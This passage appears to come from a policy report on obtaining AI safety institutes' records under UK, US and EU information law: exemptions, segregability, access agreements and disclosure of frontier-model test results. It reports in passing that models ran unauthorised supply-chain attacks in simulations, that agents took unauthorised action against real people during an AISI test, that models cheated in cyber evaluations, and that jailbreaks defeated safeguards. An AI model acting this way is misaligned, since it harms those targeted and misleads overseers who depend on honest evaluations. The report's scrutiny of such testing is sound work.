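The government should find it much easier to withhold the draft executive order. The draft dates from nine days before Trump signed the final version, and according to Bot Mutiny it includes a discussion of legal authority between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. All three privileges plausibly apply. The agencies must also show that they reasonably foresee harm from release, but lawyers may well be less candid if they expect the public to read their comments on a draft.

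The draft is still an odd response to Protect Democracy's request for records identifying the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, but it was the only record the government listed. The signed order cites only the president's authority under the Constitution and the laws of the United States. Unless the search missed something, the agencies may have no separate document explaining which laws permit either programme. That would be useful to know, especially for members of Congress deciding whether to pass a law on the subject.

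### Whether there was nothing to release

The letter says that none of the 60 pages contains any segregable information, which seems unlikely for the framework. Some of its contents, such as the review period of up to 30 days and the statement that participation is voluntary, must overlap with the published order. The index already discloses the framework's title and date. Headings, definitions and instructions for contacting the government may also be harmless to release.

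The emails may contain less. They average under two pages, so a typical one could be little more than a list of approved customers. But if an email also includes conditions for access or officials' reasons for rejecting an organisation, the government could black out the names and release the rest.

Its best answer is a 2026 case about export controls, summarised by FOIA Advisor, in which a court repeated its view that "segregation is not required" for records properly withheld under Exemption 3. The court relied on the 2016 amendments to the Freedom of Information Act, which do not require agencies to release information that another law forbids them to disclose. But the court also found that the agency had carried out an adequate review, so the result did not depend on that view. The ruling also helps only if the 2015 Act covers the whole record. If that Act protects only one paragraph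 about securing a model, the remaining pages are not "properly withheld" under Exemption 3.

The government can also argue that passages that are harmless individually would be revealing together, as British authorities do with the mosaic argument. Courts presume that agencies have met their duty to separate exempt material unless the requester provides some evidence that they haven't. As evidence, Protect Democracy can cite the published order and news reports about the framework's contents.

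A judge has to consider whether part of a withheld record can be released, even if the requester doesn't raise the question. In *Trans-Pacific Policing Agreement v. U.S. Customs Service* (1999), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., sent a case back because the district judge had not considered whether customs officials could release some digits of a long product code while withholding the others. Judges can therefore be expected to check whether a seven-page policy contains harmless sentences that can be released.

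Another ruling from the same district court shows that judges can side only partly with an agency that withholds records about its AI. On 14 October 2026, in *Tax Analysts v. IRS*, Judge Cooper ruled on a request for "data cards" describing the IRS's AI models. The Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview* reports that the agency had withheld much of the information under the exemption for law enforcement techniques, and that Cooper granted its motion for judgment only in part.

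As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on the exemptions claimed for the framework. Protect Democracy can ask the judge to read the records in private. Judges are often reluctant to do this when a case involves thousands of pages, but these records total only a few. The judge could then check whether the framework contains real security details or mainly instructions to companies on what to send, to whom and when.

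## Test results held by AI safety institutes and regulators

Protect Democracy is trying to get the rules for testing frontier models. The British institute, AISI, and its American counterpart CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), hold most of the results of such tests. As of early December 2026, no court or tribunal in either country appears to have ruled on a request to disclose an evaluation of a frontier model, and the ICO does not appear to have issued a decision notice on such a request.

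### What the institutes hold

CAISI gets early access to models through agreements with their developers. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies. MeriTalk reports that CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

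NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on models still unreleased at the time. Developers often provide versions with some or all safeguards removed, so evaluators can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Officials from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. NIST does not appear to have published the text of any of these agreements.

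The British government has published its memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as a minister noted in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* promises AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. The working terms of a test would be more informative, since they might cover how long AISI can use an unreleased model, how it must protect the model, and whether the developer can object to a finding before AISI publishes it. If AISI has negotiated such terms in writing, section 41 should not normally cover them, for the same reason it did not cover Ryanair's deal with Derry council.

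Both institutes also tell developers privately about weaknesses they find. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary collaborations of this kind with Anthropic and OpenAI. After the two companies fixed problems that CAISI and AISI had found, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) gave no details and referred readers to the companies' own blog posts. Each company chose what to publish about the government's findings on its own product, though the posts may well be accurate.

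The files also contain briefings for ministers and work by contractors. Find a Tender, the government's procurement website, has a notice for a £5 million contract to support AISI's research and evaluations. Requesters could ask for any report the contractor delivers.

### What the institutes publish

AISI published its first test results in May 2024. Its *Fourth progress report* explains that AISI had tested publicly available models the month before. It identified the models only by colour. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports that fairly simple prompts could often defeat the models' safeguards, but outsiders could not tell which companies' models were affected. People immediately started guessing which models AISI had tested. The BBC's technology editor doubted that they included OpenAI's new GPT-4o, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute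 releases LLM safety results* (2024).

AISI soon began naming the models it tested. In November 2024 it and its US counterpart published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they published one of OpenAI's o1. AISI had evaluated 16 models in its first year. Ilott and Leung, who ran the institute at the time, wrote in *Our First Year* that it could not release all the results because "they often contain sensitive material". They did not say how much it was withholding or whose information it was protecting.

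In December 2025 AISI published a longer analysis of two years of tests, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It found that models beat AISI's expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions by up to 60%, and were up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. It also measured how long AISI staff took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, according to the UK Government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which also announced that the report would become a regular publication. Such trends are useful for policy, but less so for a hospital or a bank deciding whether to buy a particular company's model.

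AISI's reports on named models fill some of that gap. In 2026, AISI published cyber evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3. On 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks tamper with software that other programs depend on. AISI also reported a failure of its own, in which AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. A follow-up in October examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved this way.

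AISI has published findings that embarrass developers, and at least one that embarrassed AISI itself, but it chooses what to publish and when. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. The minister replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

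CAISI has published much less about its tests of American models than one would expect from 40 evaluations. One of its most detailed reports, from September 2025, covered models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download those models, so CAISI needed no access agreement, and it had no relationship with the developer to protect. If officials did tell CAISI in 2026 to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, freedom of information requests will matter more in the US than in the UK.

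### Requests so far

AISI is not itself a public authority, so its parent department answers requests for its records. That was DSIT until July 2026, when the government broke the department up. The UK Government's *Machinery of Government changes* gave responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office, and AISI's GOV.UK page, *AI Security Institute*, now describes it as part of that department. On 30 November, the page on AISI's own website carrying de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still placed AISI within DSIT. The 20 working days for a response begin only when the right department receives the request, so requests should go to the Cabinet Office.

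The published requests about AISI have mostly concerned money, meetings and people. In September 2024 someone asked about an invitation-only AISI conference in San Francisco, including its budget, guest list and selection criteria. DSIT's *FOI2024-00412* (2024) records a partial release a week later, without the guests' names. The requester then asked for the guests' organisations instead, and for the selection criteria, which the first answer had left out. DSIT's *FOI2024-00441* (2024) lists the outcome as "information disclosed". The second request succeeded within ten days because it no longer asked for personal data.

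DSIT also disclosed in its *Response* (2024) that it had spent £27.7 million on the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Another request led it to publish a declaration of interests by Matt Clifford, a government adviser on AI, according to its reply. Such declarations are worth requesting for anyone who helps run or oversee the tests, since many people qualified to do so have worked for the developers or invested in them.

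The consultancy Valliance asked what had come of the government's memorandum with OpenAI. The department replied in March 2026 that it had "not undertaken any trials" under the memorandum, according to UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026). This reply is narrower than the headline because it covers only trials under the memorandum, which may not include AISI's tests of OpenAI's models. The same month, a minister told Parliament that OpenAI was working with the Ministry of Justice. A requester who wants to know about testing should ask for "testing" or "evaluations" instead of "trials".

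Requesters can obtain some briefings for ministers. In June 2025 DSIT released some of the briefings and notes from Peter Kyle's meetings with technology companies, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft (*Response*, 2025). The Australian Department of Industry (2026) released emails in which officials gathered material for ministers before a meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Ministers can also publish AISI's correspondence at any time. The government put AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) online the day after it was dated.

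In the US, the conservative legal group Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF) asked NIST in March 2025 for two years of communications between the US AI Safety Institute and members of its research consortium. The request covered every message containing words such as "misinformation" or "harmful bias", and every other institute document that used them (ADF, 2025). ADF does not appear to have published a reply. Such a search would probably produce thousands of policy emails and few test results.

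None of these requests was for the results of testing a model. They show that the British department would release routine information about AISI quickly, but they are poor evidence of how it would treat a report on a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

### A request for one full report

Suppose someone asks the Cabinet Office for AISI's full report on GPT-6 Astra, and asks NIST for any report CAISI has written on the same model. The Cabinet Office could hardly refuse to confirm that AISI had tested the model, because AISI has published a summary. A request for a single report should also fall within the cost limit. If the requester also asked for all transcripts, officials could reasonably object that reading months of AI agents' activity would take too long.

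The report would probably contain five kinds of material, and the exemptions apply differently to each.

| Part of the report | Main UK exemptions | Main US exemptions | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical information from OpenAI | 41, 43 | 4 | Withheld, except what OpenAI has already published |
| The institute's own scores | 22A, 36 | 5 for drafts | The best chance of release, especially for overall scores |
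| Test methods | 22A, 24, 36 | 1 if classified | General methods released, unused test questions withheld |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | 24, 31, 43 | 1, 4 | Severity perhaps released, working attacks withheld |
| Input from security agencies | 23 or 24 | 1, 3 | Withheld |

The institutes can most easily withhold OpenAI's technical information, under section 41 in the UK and Exemption 4 in the US, because they obtained it from the company.

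The scores are different because the institute produced them. OpenAI may have given AISI access to the model, but AISI's staff designed the test, ran it and interpreted the results, so it is hard to see how AISI "obtained" the findings from the company. A US federal judge drew the same distinction in *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1999), rejecting an Exemption 4 claim over a government audit because the audit contained the government's own analysis and did not merely summarise what the audited body had supplied. A model evaluation is much like an audit in this respect. The company could still object to the release of any passage that would let a reader work out its technical secrets.

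AISI could also cite section 22A of the UK Act to withhold its scores. This section protects information from a continuing research programme if the authority plans to publish a report of the research, even one that omits the information, and early release would harm the programme, its participants or the authority. AISI could argue that unpublished scores belong to its continuing work on cyber capabilities. However, the exemption has a public interest test, and the argument would be weak for a finished test whose conclusions AISI has already announced. It would be stronger for unfinished tests that might give a misleading result.

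The US has no equivalent exemption. In *Burka v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1996), an agency tried to withhold data from a smoking survey under Exemption 5 because its researchers had not finished publishing their work. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the claim. CAISI could still withhold a draft report, but Exemption 5 does not normally cover facts that are separable from officials' opinions.

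AISI would find it hard to argue that its methods in general are secret, because it has published Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, along with dozens of tests and parts of its other research software. It has a much better reason to withhold questions it plans to reuse. A developer could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model would then score well without being more capable or safer.

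The test conditions are worth requesting separately, because a score means little without them. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations. It has also found that an AI agent's measured ability changes when it can use more computing power. A reader of the GPT-6 Astra report would therefore need to know how much computing power AISI allowed and how it dealt with cheating. Neither fact would help anyone attack a computer. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic object to the lack of common testing standards between AISI and CAISI.

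Weaknesses in safeguards are the most dangerous part of the report to release. Anyone with the wording of a successful jailbreak could repeat it until OpenAI fixed the problem. In the UK, section 31 should cover this wording because criminals could use it, and section 24 might too. But AISI can describe how serious a weakness is without explaining how to exploit it, as it did in its trends report. A requester could reasonably ask how long it took to break the safeguards, what general type of harmful request got through, and whether the developer fixed the problem before release. The case for secrecy also weakens once OpenAI has fixed the flaw, unless the same attack works on other models.

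CAISI would have fewer ways to withhold this material if it were unclassified. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a long-standing practice of using Exemption 2, which concerns an agency's personnel rules, to withhold information that might help people do harm. The Navy had used it to withhold maps showing the likely effects of explosions at an ammunition depot in Washington state. Exemption 7 covers some dangerous information, but only in records compiled for law enforcement, and CAISI does not enforce laws. It could use Exemption 4 if the weakness revealed something confidential about OpenAI's product. Otherwise it would probably have to rely on classification, and its agreements already provide for classified testing.

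The security agencies' contributions would almost certainly stay secret in both the UK and the US. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, so section 23 covers anything the centre supplied. In the US, a 1959 law lets the NSA withhold information about its activities, and courts accept that law as grounds for withholding under Exemption 3. A requester should therefore ask separately for the chapters that the institute's staff wrote.

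Under the UK Supreme Court's 2025 ruling, the Cabinet Office could combine its reasons for withholding any passage covered by more than one qualified exemption. Fewer exemptions apply to a table of overall scores than to a chapter on jailbreaks, so the ruling is much less of an obstacle to releasing the table. The most promising UK request would therefore be for the scores, the test conditions and the number of serious weaknesses that OpenAI had not fixed by the release date.

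### Cooperative research agreements

A US statute, 15 U.S.C. 3710a, could protect much more of CAISI's work, depending on what kind of agreement CAISI has signed. The statute allows a federal laboratory to make a cooperative research and development agreement with a company. Each side contributes staff, equipment or other resources to a joint project, and the government does not pay the company. The laboratory may not disclose confidential commercial information it obtains from its partner.

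The protection also covers some of the laboratory's own findings. The laboratory's director may protect a result for up to five years, including from freedom of information requests, if it would have been confidential commercial information had it come from the company. Five years is longer than the commercial life of almost any frontier model. CAISI could then withhold some of its own findings about GPT-6 Astra even though Exemption 4 alone does not cover them.

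It is unclear whether the statute applies. NIST called the 2024 agreements memoranda of understanding, and its announcement of the 2026 agreements gave no legal form. Neither announcement mentions cooperative research and development agreements, which NIST did use for the research consortium that Alliance Defending Freedom asked about. A memorandum could still meet the statutory definition of such an agreement if each side contributes resources to a specified research project.

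A requester should ask for the access agreement as well as the report. If NIST relies on this statute, the requester can ask which agreement it means and whether the director decided to protect the results, because the five-year protection is optional. The requester can also dispute whether a particular result is commercial information. A finding that a model attacked other people's software in a simulation might hurt sales, but as the case about execution drugs showed, bad publicity does not by itself make information commercial.

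### Whether disclosure would end voluntary access

The argument against disclosure that most directly concerns the institutes' future is that developers would stop giving them models if requesters could obtain the results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to demand a model. A company that feared disclosure could refuse access or supply less information. The government would then know less about dangerous capabilities, and the public would gain nothing because there would be no report to request. In the UK the Cabinet Office would probably make this argument under section 36.

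An American court has accepted a similar argument about nuclear safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear power companies set up an institute that studied incidents at their plants and gave its reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the commission did not publish them. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the appeals court in Washington held that commercial information supplied voluntarily is confidential if the supplier would not normally make it public. The judges worried that disclosure would make companies less willing to cooperate. That argument is stronger for AISI and CAISI, because they cannot demand information by law, as the commission could. But the case offers much less support for withholding a government institute's own measurements, because the reports in that case were written by the industry.

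AISI's access to new models is fragile. In September 2026 Anthropic did not give it the new Mythos 5.1 model, which raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). It then emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US had tested them. A US official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI regained access after 17 days.

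The episode supports the claim that developers can withdraw at any time, but freedom of information played no part in it. AISI also published its unflattering report on GPT-6 Astra in the middle of the dispute and still regained access two weeks later. Developers have their own reasons to cooperate, because AISI finds flaws that they can fix before criminals find them, and because they can tell customers that a government has tested their product.

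A department that argues disclosure would make developers stop cooperating should have to produce evidence from them. The department could ask OpenAI whether it would withdraw if AISI released its overall scores, and why that would be worse than the reports AISI already publishes. Tribunals doubted departments' predictions that disclosure would ruin project reviews, but officials had to take part in those reviews, while OpenAI can stop cooperating. A tribunal would therefore have good reason to take a specific warning from a developer seriously.

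The argument for disclosure is that the public cannot otherwise judge the testing. Someone who reads only the summaries AISI chooses to publish can't tell whether it ran the right tests, had enough time before release or persuaded the company to fix what it found. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". It listed the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in the UK's rules. Only the full reports would show how often AISI and a developer disagreed and who prevailed. AISI's accident during a cyber test is another reason for scrutiny, because AISI's work can itself put people at risk.

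Parliament could in theory inspect the reports on the public's behalf, but its access has been limited too. The Business and Trade Committee (2026), as it was then called, complained in September that AISI had taken almost two months to answer its request for a meeting. AISI then offered a date when members would be away.

The argument about access seems persuasive for a developer's technical documents and for tests of unreleased models. It is much weaker for overall results on a released model, which AISI often publishes anyway. AISI could avoid most of the problem by stating in its access agreements which results it will publish and how soon after release. Developers would then know the terms before handing over a model and could hardly claim to have expected secrecy.

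### What newer laws keep secret and make public

Where laws require developers to report on their models, the government does not have to rely on developers' goodwill for that information. But these laws also give companies a good deal of confidentiality.

| Law | What developers give the authorities | What developers publish |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Full model reports, serious incident reports and, on request, technical documentation | A summary of the training content and, in some cases, summaries of their safety framework and model reports |
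| California's SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of risks from using models inside the company | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Reports of safety incidents, normally within 72 hours | A safety framework and information about their models |

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers that have signed the code of practice also send a model report to the European Commission's AI Office before they put a model on the market. In the report, the developer explains how it tested the model, what it found and why it considers the risks acceptable. These reports could be even more useful than AISI's because they cover the developer's safety decision as well as the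 test results.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and anyone else who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. It specifically protects trade secrets, source code, investigations and national security. The Commission could not refuse a request for a model report merely by citing this duty, just as it could not rely solely on the confidentiality rules for EU research.

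EU courts have dealt with similar files in two ways. In *Commission v. Éditions Odile Jacob* (2012), the Court of Justice let the Commission presume that documents from a merger investigation were confidential. In *PTC Therapeutics v. European Medicines Agency* (2020), it refused to recognise such a presumption for a report on trials of a muscular dystrophy drug. The company had tried to stop the agency from releasing the report but had not explained specifically how disclosure would harm it. A developer's routine report on an AI model seems closer to the drug report. Papers from an AI Office investigation of a developer would be more like the merger file, and much harder to get.

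California's exemption is more rigid. SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports, their summaries of risks from internal use and certain whistleblower reports from the state's public records law, so a requester cannot argue that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the harm. The exemption covers the reports themselves, so officials might need another reason to withhold their own emails about how they responded to an incident.

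In return, large developers must publish more than before. Their report on each new frontier model must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This description is a little like a Vaughn index, except that the company writes it and no judge routinely checks it. The duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so they would not cover a very capable model trained with less.

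From 2027 California will also publish an annual summary of critical safety incidents. It will be anonymised and combined, much like AISI's first results in 2024, so readers may learn how many serious incidents there were but not which company's model caused them. New York's law likewise exempts developers' incident reports from the state's public records law.

These publications can still help someone request records elsewhere. If a developer reports in California that AISI tested a model for cyber risks, the Cabinet Office can't plausibly refuse to confirm that the test took place. If the developer also summarises the result, AISI will find it harder to argue that releasing its own version would breach confidence.

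The UK has no comparable law. The government planned in 2024 to give AISI its own legal basis, and the committee's report in November 2026 listed the lack of statutory powers to obtain models as another gap. Such a law would largely answer the argument that disclosure would end AISI's access to models, since developers could no longer refuse it. But it could also make information requests harder, because British laws that give regulators compulsory powers often forbid them to disclose what they collect. The Communications Act 2003, for example, restricts what the media regulator Ofcom can reveal about particular businesses. Section 44 exempts information covered by such a ban, whatever the public interest in releasing it. A law giving AISI the power to demand models would therefore need to include a duty to publish results if the public is to see more of them than it does now.
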